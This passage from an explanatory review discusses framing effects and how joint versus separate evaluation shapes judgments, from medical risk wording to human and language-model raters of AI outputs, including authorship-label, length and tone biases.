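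The researchers also varied how quickly people decided. When both versions were on view, hurried people were less consistent than a control group given no instructions about speed, but people told to slow down were no more consistent than the control group. People who scored well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were more consistent in general, and especially when they saw both versions together. Noticing that two descriptions match seems to take some effort or skill that extra time alone doesn't provide.

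Many people who see both wordings of a question do not notice that they are equivalent, or do not care. Researchers who ask both versions usually hide the connection with filler questions or a delay, because they expect people who spot it to answer consistently. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018) tested that expectation in three experiments in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*. Framing effects appeared even without filler or delay, and the researchers found no convincing evidence that hiding the connection was worth the trouble. They suggest that people may not regard the two versions as the same question, in which case comparing their answers is a poor test of coherence.

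These experiments measure consistency, which is a weaker standard than correctness. On the disease problem, a person who chooses the certain option twice is consistent, and so is one who chooses the gamble twice. Two people with identical values could read the versions in opposite orders, each give the same answer both times, and still disagree with each other because of the wording each read first.

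Even when facts are available, people who answer both wordings consistently can still be wrong. One of Lawson and colleagues' problems asks how healthy a man is if he gets 80% of his calories from foods other than dessert or, in the other wording, 20% from desserts. Someone who reads the 80% version first may call him healthy, then see that the 20% version is equivalent and call him healthy again. But a dietitian might say that anyone who gets a fifth of their calories from dessert eats too much of it.

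### Both descriptions in one question

A doctor can give patients both survival and mortality figures instead of choosing one. Gigerenzer (2014) recommends this as a neutral format, for example telling patients that five years after an operation, 90% of patients are alive and 10% are not. Patients who hear both figures before deciding have not already given an answer that they might repeat, although they still hear one figure first.

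Several experiments have compared responses to a description that combines both wordings with responses to each wording alone. The combined result can fall between the other two or close to one of them. In either case, it is hard to tell whether it shows what people think when wording does not distort their judgment.

The classic medical example is a choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carries a risk of immediate death but offers better long-term survival. When LeBoeuf and Shafir repeated this problem, 27% of students chose radiation after reading survival figures and 51% after reading mortality figures. McNeil, Pauker and Tversky (1988) added a version that gave both sets of figures. LeBoeuf and Shafir count this approach among the partly successful ways to reduce the effect of wording.

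In *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding and Hypothetical Treatment*, Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002) asked 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia about preventive surgery. Some saw graphs of survival over time, some saw graphs of deaths over time, and some saw both. People who saw only the graphs of deaths were less willing to have surgery. Those who saw both answered much like those who saw only the survival graphs.

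The experiment also tested whether people could read the graphs. Those who saw only the graph of deaths made more mistakes than either of the other groups, so people who saw both graphs may have relied on the one they found easier to understand. That is a reason to give their answers some credit, but because they understood the graphs better, not because the two wordings balanced each other.

Perneger and Agoritsas (2011), in *Doctors and Patients' Susceptibility to Framing Bias*, surveyed 1,431 doctors and 1,121 recently hospitalised patients about an imaginary trial of a new drug. The table shows the share in each group who rated the new drug as more effective than the old one:

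| How the survey described the results | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of 96% with the new drug, 94% with the old | 52% | 52% |
| Mortality of 4% with the new drug, 6% with the old | 68% | 67% |
| Mortality reduced by a third | 94% | 89% |
| All three | 70% | 71% |

The answers to the full description were close to those for mortality rates alone. Perneger and Agoritsas concluded that these rates are the least biased way to describe a trial.

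That conclusion depends on the full description being a neutral standard, which is doubtful. The average of the three single formats is 71% for doctors and 69% for patients, almost the same as the result for all three together. The respondents may have relied on the mortality rates, or each format may have influenced some of them as it did when shown alone. If each format had its own influence, a survey that left out the reduction by a third would probably have produced a lower "fully informed" figure. The three descriptions are also not equivalent, because a reduction by a third could mean from 6% to 4% or from 60% to 40%.

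It is also not obvious that 70% is the right answer. In the literal sense, the new drug was more effective in every version, but some of the people who denied this may have meant that a difference of two percentage points is too small to matter. The results support either reading.

Kreiner and Gamliel (2016) studied descriptions that express the same information in two ways, such as the share of successes and the share of failures. They found that giving both shares weakened the framing effect in both written and spoken messages.

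When people see both wordings, their average response can fall between the two single-wording results even if no individual combined the descriptions. This would happen if, for example, half of the patients in a study settled on the survival figure and half on the mortality figure. LeBoeuf and Shafir compare alternative frames with the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see in either of two orientations but not in both at once. They suggest that people who know both descriptions usually feel pulled back and forth between them.

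### Rival speakers

In politics, people often hear opposing descriptions from opposing sides, but these usually stress different considerations rather than reword the same fact. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), for example, asked whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. About 85% of people said yes when the question mentioned the importance of free speech, but only 45% did when it mentioned the risk of violence. These are separate reasons, so someone who hears both has more to consider than someone who hears one.

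People's answers followed their general political values more closely when Sniderman and Theriault presented both sides than when they presented only one. This is a stronger result than people giving the same answer twice, because it suggests that hearing an opposing argument helps them find the position that fits their principles. It does not show that the position is right.

Druckman (2004) ran a similar test with problems like the disease problem, where the two descriptions are equivalent. People who read one version and then saw the opposing one before answering showed much weaker framing effects, and often none. Discussion weakened the effects similarly when the group included people who had read different versions, but less when everyone had read the same one.

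Nobody in Druckman's experiment had to answer the first version before seeing the second. That may be why the first wording influenced people less than it did in Lawson and colleagues' study, where people answered both. If so, showing people both descriptions before they answer is better than asking them to reconsider afterwards.

Whether opposing descriptions cancel each other out can depend on how persuasive each one is. Chong and Druckman (2007) studied opinions about a hate-group rally and a plan to limit urban growth, after asking other people to rate how persuasive various arguments were. People who heard two strong arguments on opposite sides held about the same opinions, on average, as people who heard neither. When people heard a strong argument and an opposing weak one, their opinions moved towards the strong one. The weak argument sometimes pushed people towards the opposing side,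 and repeating it did not make it more effective.

In this experiment, a "strong" argument was one that people had found persuasive, whether or not it was sound. An argument may persuade because it is vivid or familiar. Hearing both sides protects people from a speaker who would otherwise be unopposed, but it protects them much less when the better argument is duller.

### What the choice of wording tells a listener

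Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued that a listener can have good reason to respond to wording, because speakers don't choose their words at random. If so, the framing effect isn't always an error that a second description might correct. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were more likely to call a container "half empty" if it had started full than if it had started empty. Someone who hears "half empty" can therefore guess, with better than even odds, that the container held more before.

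The same applies to medicine. Speakers are more likely to mention a treatment's survival rate when it saves more people than the usual treatment does. "90% survive" and "10% die" are equivalent, but a patient who hears a doctor use the first wording also gets a hint that the survival rate is good for this disease, while the second wording hints that it is poor.

Some invented figures show how strong this evidence could be. Suppose that half of all new treatments are better than the usual one, and that doctors quote survival for 80% of the better treatments but for only 40% of the worse ones. A patient who hears a survival figure should then put the chance that the treatment is better than usual at

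$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{2}{3}$$

A patient who hears a mortality figure should put it at one in four. If a hospital requires every doctor to quote both figures, the patient can infer nothing from the wording and should return to one in two.

Leong and colleagues (2017) tested whether such inferences can produce a framing effect. Some people read a basketball player's record as shots made and others as shots missed. Both groups then estimated how well players do on average. Those who read about shots made gave a lower average, which implied that this player was better than most. The researchers then gave these estimates to other people, along with a neutral description of the player. These people's ratings showed the usual framing effect, although they had never seen the original wording. Sher and McKenzie's programmer experiment had the same two-stage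 design.

When Leong and colleagues prevented people from drawing these inferences, the framing effect weakened but did not disappear, so inference is probably not the only cause. A positive word may also make people feel better about whatever it describes.

Showing people both wordings removes the hint given by the choice of wording, whether or not that hint was accurate. In an experiment, the researcher assigns the wording at random, so any inference from it is mistaken and people are better off seeing both. Customers are also better off seeing both when a salesperson chooses the wording to mislead them. But a doctor may choose it to express an honest opinion. Gigerenzer suggests that some doctors do this on purpose, because they fear a lawsuit if an explicit recommendation goes wrong or because they have only a gut feeling. Their patients lose that opinion if they hear both figures and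 no advice.

The doctor can easily make up for this loss by also saying how patients usually fare with other treatments, or by giving an opinion. The patient then has the information that they could otherwise only infer from the wording. Less information is lost when the speakers are rivals, because listeners know that each side picked the description that suited it.

It is unclear how far this applies to text from a language model. A model that has learned from human writing may reproduce the tendency to mention survival when survival is high. But if it is also trained on people's preferences, it may learn to use whichever wording they like, and readers could then infer little about the treatment from the wording. A rater who responds to a model's wording might be using information it conveys about the treatment or might just find the phrase pleasant.

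### Swapping the authorship labels

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested how judgments of literary style change when two texts stay the same and only the information around them changes. They took 30 exercises, in English translation, from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story in 99 styles, and had the language model GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models judged which of two passages better matched a given style.

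Some judges saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw labels that Haverals and Martin had swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared to be Queneau's. The table shows how often they chose the passage by GPT-4:

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels raised GPT-4's share by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among models. All 13 models favoured the passage with the human label. The models were available by mid-2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

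The task was to say which passage fitted the style, and that doesn't depend on who wrote it. A false label of authorship is therefore a distractor feature, one that sways the judge although it is irrelevant to the stated criterion. Its influence is not strictly a framing effect, because the label changes what the judge believes about the facts. Every judge saw both passages together, so comparing them did not remove this influence. Haverals and Martin did not have anyone judge a single passage, so we can't tell from their results whether comparison made the influence larger or smaller.

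Part of the effect on people may have been reasonable, because the original label named Queneau, and a reader unsure what a style should sound like might defer to the writer who invented the exercise. To check whether his name mattered, Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plainer labels, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and with one that credited "an award-winning AI". The bias remained about as large, but only language models took part in these follow-ups, so Queneau's name may still explain some of the effect on people.

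One exercise banned the letter "e", a rule that anyone could check. Queneau's translator followed it, while GPT-4 broke it nine times. Language models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when the labels were correct and 64% when they were swapped, so that its version was labeled as human. People chose it 39% of the time with correct labels and 18% with swapped ones. Each condition had only about 30 to 40 judgments, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the models clearly penalized broken rules less when the text was labeled as human.

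In a second experiment, 14 language models each compared Queneau's passages with passages written by the same 14 models, once with correct labels and once with the labels swapped. The models changed their verdict about which text was better in 32.5% of 5,846 cases.

Language models sometimes change their verdicts even when nothing else has changed, but that explains few of these cases. The share of verdicts favouring the AI passage rose from 39.9% with correct labels to 65.7% with swapped ones. The arithmetic used for the disease problem implies that the models switched towards the text with the human label in about 29% of cases and away from it in about 3%.

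The models also explained each choice, and they often applied the same criterion differently when the labels changed. When a model discussed rule-following under both labellings, it used that criterion to favour different texts about 30% of the time. The corresponding figure for clarity was 9%. A dialect passage could be described as authentic when it had a human label and exaggerated when it had an AI label. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so they may not reveal what caused the choice. But a developer who read only one explanation would probably find it reasonable and would have no sign that the label had mattered.

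Each model judged both labellings, which is different from seeing them together. If each judgment came in a fresh prompt, as is usual, neither prompt showed the model that the labels had been swapped or gave it an earlier answer to repeat. Its judgments are then like the first answers of two separate groups of students, where framing effects are strongest.

Haverals and Martin deliberately showed each human participant only one kind of labelling, so that nobody would discover the manipulation. Their experiment therefore does not directly test what human raters do when they see both. Such a test would show a rater the same two passages under each labelling and vary which labelling came first. A rater who noticed the swap might ignore the labels from then on or might stick with the first verdict, and researchers could distinguish these reactions only by varying the order.

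With a language model, a developer can run both labellings and average the results. The average share for the AI passage across correct and swapped labels was 52.8% in the second experiment, compared with 54.5% without labels. In the first experiment, the averages were 47.0% for models and 54.7% for people, compared with 49.4% and 55.3% without labels. Averaging comes close to removing the labels' overall effect, much as showing each pair in both orders can offset position bias. But it does not make individual verdicts reliable. A model that picks whichever text has the human label will choose each text once, which amounts to a tie. Hiding the labels is also simpler than averaging over them.

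Developers cannot hide wording in the same way, because every answer has a tone and emphasis. They could ask a model to rewrite each answer in the other's tone and have a judge compare all the versions. But a rewrite may add or lose content, in which case the judge is no longer comparing two descriptions of the same thing.

In the disease problem, someone who notices that the two descriptions are equivalent can make the same choice for both. In pairwise comparison, a rater who must pick the better of two chatbot answers cannot treat equivalent answers equally unless the form allows a tie. If the answers are "the treatment works for 90% of patients" and "the treatment fails for 10% of patients", even a rater who sees that they agree has to choose one, and the reward model is then trained on a preference for wording alone.

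## Human raters of AI outputs

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early test, found that pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring often disagreed about which of two chatbot answers was better. The study used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model of the time. Some workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk scored single answers from 1 to 7. Others saw both answers and chose the better one or called them equal. Four workers judged each item.

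Bansal and colleagues then turned the scores into rankings, so that an answer with a 5 beat an answer with a 4, and compared these rankings with the choices. The two methods gave different verdicts on 59.4% of the pairs:

| | Workers chose A | Workers chose "equal" | Workers chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A scored higher** | 13.1% | 8.2% | 7.8% |
| **Equal scores** | 12.4% | 13.3% | 15.1% |
| **B scored higher** | 6.4% | 9.3% | 14.2% |

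Most of the disagreement involves ties. In 45.0% of pairs, one method produced a winner and the other a tie. The methods produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs, about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

Ties also arise differently in the two methods. Workers who compared answers had to declare a tie by pressing a button labelled with an instruction to use it sparingly. When answers are scored separately, two can get the same score without anyone deciding that they are equally good. Rounding may also have added ties. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement among workers, they averaged three scores and rounded to a whole number, so averages of 4.7 and 5.3 would both become 5.

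Even so, the methods agreed little more often than chance would produce. If they were unrelated but each produced ties and winners as often as it did here, the expected agreement would be

$$0.408 \times 0.309 + 0.291 \times 0.320 + 0.300 \times 0.371 \approx 0.33$$

The observed figure was 40.6%, about 8 percentage points higher. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

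### Noise, scale or mode

Much of this disagreement would probably have occurred even if everyone had used the same method. Bansal and colleagues measured how often one worker's choice matched the majority of three others who had compared the same pair. Agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side called the pair equal. Scoring the table above the same way gives 63.1% (40.6 plus half of 45.0). Workers who compared answers therefore agreed with those who scored them separately about as well as they agreed with each other.

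The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because the table combines several workers' judgments on each side, which should make its verdicts steadier than one worker's choice. The method may therefore still have had some effect. When Bansal and colleagues repeated the analysis with different sets of three workers, the rate of disagreement varied little (a standard deviation of 1.6 points). But that does not rule out noise, because random errors in individual judgments would also produce a fairly stable rate over 500 pairs.

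The workers' scores also came from sequential rather than purely separate evaluation, because thirteen people gave all 4,000 scores, about 300 each. Another thirteen people made the choices, so differences in taste between the two groups may also have contributed.

Differences between people cannot fully explain the pattern, because a language model showed it too. GPT-3.5-Turbo both scored and compared the answers in 42,000 pairs, at a setting that makes its output nearly repeatable. Its scores and its comparisons gave different results for 58% of the pairs. When both methods produced a winner, the winners differed in 38% of cases. However, the instructions for scoring and comparing were also worded differently.

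The switch from scores to choices is another possible cause. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both scores and choices under joint evaluation. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers and scored each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities. They then said which answer was better and by how much, with no option for a tie.

The difference between the two helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference. When the scores were equal, annotators still showed an overall preference in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record every difference that people notice, which helps explain the many ties in the earlier study.

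The correlation probably overstates how well scores and choices agree in general, because the same person gave both within minutes and could make them match, much as students did when they answered two versions of the disease problem. Wang and colleagues also dropped the 10% of pairs on which annotators disagreed most. Still, changing the response scale seems to matter much less when the same people see both answers throughout.

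Bansal and colleagues also collected scores on the same 1-to-7 scale for both answers in a pair shown together. The rankings from these scores differed from those based on separate scores for 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as the choices did, so the response scale probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement. But they do not report how often a second round of separate scores would have conflicted with the first, so noise could still account for much of the 58%. They also do not state whether people or a model gave the new scores.

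### What the raters paid attention to

For an AI developer, the rate of disagreement matters less than whether comparison directs attention to accuracy or to style.

*Peering Through Preferences* gives two opposite accounts of how people judged denser answers. According to its abstract, people gave denser answers higher scores but preferred accuracy when they compared answers. In the body, Bansal and colleagues describe an example where people preferred the denser answer when comparing but penalised it when they scored it alone.

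In that example, the prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words involving two people and the word "peeling". One answer was short and followed some of the instructions. The other, a rambling story about two people peeling an orange, followed hardly any. Raters who saw only one answer gave the short one an average of about 4 and the story about 2, mostly because of the broken instructions. Of the three people who compared the answers, two preferred the story. One thought it made more sense, and the other liked that it turned the task into a riddle and found the short answer boring. Nobody mentioned density, which is the researchers' own description.

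This example is one of 50 prompts for which the researchers collected explanations, with three people judging each item. If it were typical, comparison would be making raters less careful about instructions. In another example, one answer was factually correct and the other was wrong, and raters favoured the correct one under both methods. A few examples cannot establish which account is right in general.

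People comparing answers in the larger dataset showed no sign of favouring longer ones. Their chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. However, Bansal and colleagues limited Alpaca to short answers, so raters never had to choose between a concise answer and a long, padded one.

### Training and testing with the same kind of judgment

The choice of method also affected which model looked best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices. Alpaca then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model picked its favourite. People judged these picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised the share of wins, compared with taking one of Alpaca's answers at random:

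| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Separate scores | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

When people compared answers, the model trained on choices was clearly ahead. When they scored answers separately, the other model was ahead by only 0.7 points. One explanation is that training on choices leads a reward model to favour qualities that people value mainly when comparing answers. Another is that separate scores are less sensitive. Separate scoring produced more ties in the earlier data, and the researchers counted each tie as half a win, which pulls results towards 50%.

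The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the answers and a different type of network was the reward model. The version trained on scores won 47.7% to 42.0% when the judge scored answers and lost 43.9% to 47.3% when the judge compared them. Which version won still depended on the judging method when the researchers converted the scores into pairs before training, so the format of the training data cannot fully explain the pattern. But GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training data, and a reward model that imitates a judge's scores would naturally do well when the same judge scores the answers it picks.

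Wang and colleagues found a much smaller difference when annotators saw both answers, whether they were scoring the answers or choosing between them. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, their best reward model trained only on scores got 93.0 out of 100, and the best one trained only on choices got 92.7. This suggests that the form of the training data matters little when annotators work in the same evaluation mode, although the test included only comparisons.

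### Comparing stories on the same scale

The clearest evidence about evaluation mode comes from an older study of short stories. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) collected 200 writing prompts from Reddit, along with stories users had written for them, and had GPT-2, an early language model, write stories for the same prompts. Workers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability.

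Karpinska and colleagues had some workers rate one story at a time and others rate a human story and a GPT-2 story together. Nobody took part in more than one experiment. Human and GPT-2 stories got similar average ratings in separate evaluation, but the human stories scored significantly higher in joint evaluation. The response scale was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the change. Length probably doesn't explain it either, because the researchers cut every story to at most 150 words and the two kinds had nearly the same average length.

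The evaluability hypothesis fits this result well. A casual reader may not know whether to judge a paragraph against published fiction or a hasty Reddit post, and a second story provides a standard. English teachers already have a standard, and their ratings distinguished the human stories from GPT-2's. The teachers' ratings also give some reason to think the workers' joint ratings were more accurate than the workers' separate ratings.

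Comparison may have helped partly by reducing noise. Karpinska and colleagues ran the same task with the same human stories on three days, using new workers each time. The average rating for relevance was 3.71 on the first two days and 3.46 on the third. When separate groups rate two stories, shifts like that can hide a real difference between them or create a false one. Having the same person rate both stories avoids most of this problem, as it did with the dictionary prices.

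Many workers were also careless. On average, 42% of ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on each task. Someone who skims one story may give it a 4 out of habit, whereas seeing two on one screen encourages the reader to look for a difference.

### Lawyers and AI-written legal work

Experts in the story study had their own standard, but legal work is harder to judge than a paragraph of fiction. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge AI-written work on 30 tasks. The tasks came from commercial practice and included summarising a credit agreement and preparing questions for a client interview.

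Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the work at three levels of quality by instructing it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. On each task, a lawyer either compared the three versions in pairs or scored each version against a rubric, a list of specific points with marks assigned to them. The lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 rubric scores.

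| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs judged in the intended order (ties count half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlations make the difference look larger than it was for individual lawyers. Yang and colleagues calculated them after combining all the judgments on a task, with about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If 17 independent judges are each right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time, compared with only about 64% if each judge is right 54% of the time. A modest individual advantage therefore becomes a large one when a developer collects many judgments per item.

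Both measures depend on whether the intended order reflects real quality. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience reviewed the method and considered the differences realistic. The researchers also had another language model, GPT-5.4, compare pairs of drafts, and it chose the one intended to be better about two-thirds of the time. Because this check also compared drafts side by side, it may have favoured differences that are easiest to see that way.

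The most obvious such difference was length. The better version was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so someone with no legal knowledge could have picked the better version more often than the lawyers did by always choosing the longer draft.

Yang and colleagues tested the influence of length by having Claude write new versions at the lower levels that were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge 300 of these pairs. They had preferred the excellent draft 70.3% of the time in the original pairs, but now preferred it only 43.7% of the time. The researchers separated the effect of length, $L$, from everything else that favoured the excellent draft, $Q$:

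$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

This gives an $L$ of about 13 percentage points and a $Q$ of 7. Length therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the excellent drafts' original lead, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 94%.

The calculation assumes that being longer helps a draft as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the new versions differed from the old ones only in length. Some of $L$ could also be a sensible response to more thorough analysis, because a longer legal memo may cover a risk that a shorter one omits. But the new drafts came from instructions to be less thorough and precise, and the lawyers still chose them more often than not.

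A bigger difference in length did not make the lawyers more likely to choose the longer draft. In the original comparisons, they preferred the better version 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest length gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. They may have noticed which draft was longer without paying much attention to the size of the gap. This resembles the model by Dean and colleagues, in which judges learn from a comparison which option is ahead on an attribute but not by how much.

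Lawyers with at least 20 years of practice recovered the intended order least often, in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. If the order reflected only quality, more experienced lawyers should have recovered it more often. The senior group had only seven members, so the difference could be due to chance, but they may also have been less impressed by length.

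### The rubric or the separate mode

The rubric may have caused the low scores in Yang and colleagues' study, so their results do not show that lawyers judge poorly when they see one draft at a time. Lawyers comparing two drafts could rely on an overall impression, while those scoring a single draft had to award marks for particular points, whether or not those points captured what made the draft good.

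Marks on individual rubric items rarely distinguished excellent drafts from intermediate ones. When two such drafts were compared on the same item, they got equal marks about 75% of the time. The excellent draft got more marks in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. If both drafts mention a required clause, for example, each may get full marks even though only one explains what the clause means for the client. Having more lawyers use the same rubric would make the average scores more precise, but the rubric would still not measure the qualities it leaves out.

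Yang and colleagues examined 84 items from five of the rubrics and matched 80% to the six qualities they had varied, mostly to completeness. But even a relevant item can be too coarse to separate two competent drafts.

Lawyers who used the rubric also scored all three versions of a task one after another. This sequential evaluation gave them a chance to notice how the drafts differed, so the rubric is a more likely explanation than the lack of a comparison, though the study is not conclusive. Separating the two explanations would require some lawyers to give each draft an overall score on its own and others to apply the rubric to two drafts side by side.

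Rubric scores can show that a draft missed a deadline or invented a case, an advantage these results do not measure. A preference records only which draft the lawyer liked better. A firm deciding whether to send a document to a client may need to know about such errors, even if preferences rank drafts more accurately.

### Errors in a confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how tone affects people's judgments of AI answers. They gave several language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and in either complex or simple language. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained various types of error, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type themselves.

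The workers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without instructions about tone, while the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Complex language did not significantly affect how many factual errors the workers reported.

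Other workers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, and these scores correlated with how assertive the answers seemed (0.68). That correlation alone does not prove a bias, because better answers may deserve to be stated more confidently. The missed errors are stronger evidence of bias, although Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

The workers in this study scored each answer but saw two at a time, so this was joint evaluation. A confident tone still hid mistakes from them, even though they could compare two answers to the same prompt. When two answers conflict on a fact, the rater has to notice the conflict and find out which is right. A confident tone, however, takes no effort to notice and may make checking seem unnecessary.

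As an attention check in an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to the wrong prompt beside a relevant one. Workers correctly marked the misplaced answer as irrelevant, but they were also more likely to mark it as factually wrong, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Their poor opinion of the whole answer apparently affected their judgment of its facts. Asking raters about accuracy separately may therefore not prevent tone or relevance from affecting their accuracy ratings.

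### The missing experiment

Hosking and colleagues planted a feature in the outputs but used only one mode of evaluation. Karpinska and colleagues had raters judge outputs both alone and side by side, without a planted feature. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have combined the two by having human raters judge AI outputs with a planted stylistic feature in both modes. Researchers have run such experiments with LLM judges, but people may respond differently. Public votes between chatbots don't show how people judge an answer alone, because voters always see both answers.

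Some recent studies collect both separate and side-by-side judgments, but for other purposes. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) uses ratings and pairwise preferences to compare model and human replies, which differ in many ways. Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, had people judge the same AI texts by several methods, including individual ratings and pairwise choices. They wanted to improve the interface and had only five people per method, too few to measure a bias.

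In that study, participants who compared two texts had to keep scrolling between them, which is a practical problem for any such experiment. If two long answers do not fit on the screen together, a rater has to remember one while reading the other, and the judgment becomes partly sequential.

Yang and colleagues came closest to testing whether length has more influence in joint evaluation than in separate evaluation. They reversed which draft was longer, but only for lawyers who compared drafts. To complete the test, other lawyers would have needed to score the same drafts one at a time.

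A full test would also need to include real mistakes, because comparison could strengthen a bias and still improve the final judgment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that padding raises an answer's score by 0.4 points when raters see it alone and by 0.8 when they see it beside a concise answer, while a factual mistake lowers the score by 0.3 points alone and by 1.2 in comparison, because the other answer exposes it. A padded answer with the mistake would then beat a concise, correct one by 0.1 points in separate evaluation but lose by 0.4 in joint evaluation, so comparison would lead raters to the correct answer despite strengthening their bias towards padding. If neither answer contained a mistake, raters would prefer the padded one in both modes, and by twice as much in joint evaluation.

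## AI models as judges

Hsee's bookshop study used different groups of students for joint and separate evaluation. A single language model can do both because it starts each prompt afresh, which rules out differences in taste between groups. A developer can also repeat a judgment 50 times, show each pair in both orders, and have another model rewrite an answer in a different tone. Researchers have used these advantages to run the test of planted stylistic features that seems not to have been run with human raters.

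In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that AI judges looked perfectly consistent when asked to repeat their judgments because the service supplying the models had answered 99.8% of repeat requests with a stored copy of the first reply.

Results from models may not apply to people. Evaluability depends on what a judge knows, and a model may find different things easy to judge on their own than a person does. A model also doesn't get bored or have to defend its verdict to a colleague. Models also differ from one another. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimated how much of each evaluator's judgments a single set of preferences left unexplained. The error was 0.32 for GPT-4o, 1.14 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for people, whose tastes differ. By this measure, GPT-4o was much more consistent than people and Llama was slightly more consistent.

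### Rewriting the losing answer

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether comparison makes LLM judges easier to distract. The researchers took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with answers from six older chatbots, and recorded which answer each judge preferred. OpenAI's model o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave facts and figures unchanged and to keep any errors. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, the researchers counted a flip.

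The judges were four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. In pairwise comparison they chose an answer or declared a tie, and in pointwise scoring they gave each answer a score from 1 to 7. These were the average flip rates:

| How o3-mini rewrote the losing answer | Pairwise comparison | Pointwise scoring |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordier | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

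Larger models did no better. Llama 3.3 70B flipped in 37.8% of comparisons, while a Llama model with 3 billion parameters flipped in 32.8%.

Some of these flips may have been reasonable. The prompt for the flattering version called mainly for politeness and encouragement, which many users would count as merits. And because o3-mini writes far better than some of the chatbots whose answers it rewrote, it may have made the answers clearer as well as changing their tone. But the judges were given the same rewrites in both modes, so neither point explains why they flipped almost four times as often when comparing answers.

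Tripathi and colleagues also built 400 prompts whose answers a program could check. Each prompt combined a question with three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all the rules and then rewrote them in the same three styles. The researchers told the judges to consider only the rules, so the original and the rewritten version deserved a tie. Pointwise scores tied in 85–93% of cases, depending on the judge, but pairwise verdicts tied in only 2–7% and tended to favour the rewritten versions.

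In the hardest test, one answer followed every rule and the other broke one, two or three. Pairwise comparisons and pointwise scores both usually put the correct answer first. When the researchers made the faulty answer more assertive, the comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules. The accuracy of the pointwise scores hardly changed.

### Answers that only look better

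An earlier study found the same weakness in comparisons but also a strength. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested judges on two sets of answer pairs that people had already judged. One contained 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary answers from MT-Bench. The other, LLMBar-Adversarial, contained 319 pairs in which one answer followed the instruction and the other looked impressive but did not. The table shows how often the judges agreed with people:

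| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scored alone | Ordinary pairs, compared | Misleading pairs, scored alone | Misleading pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

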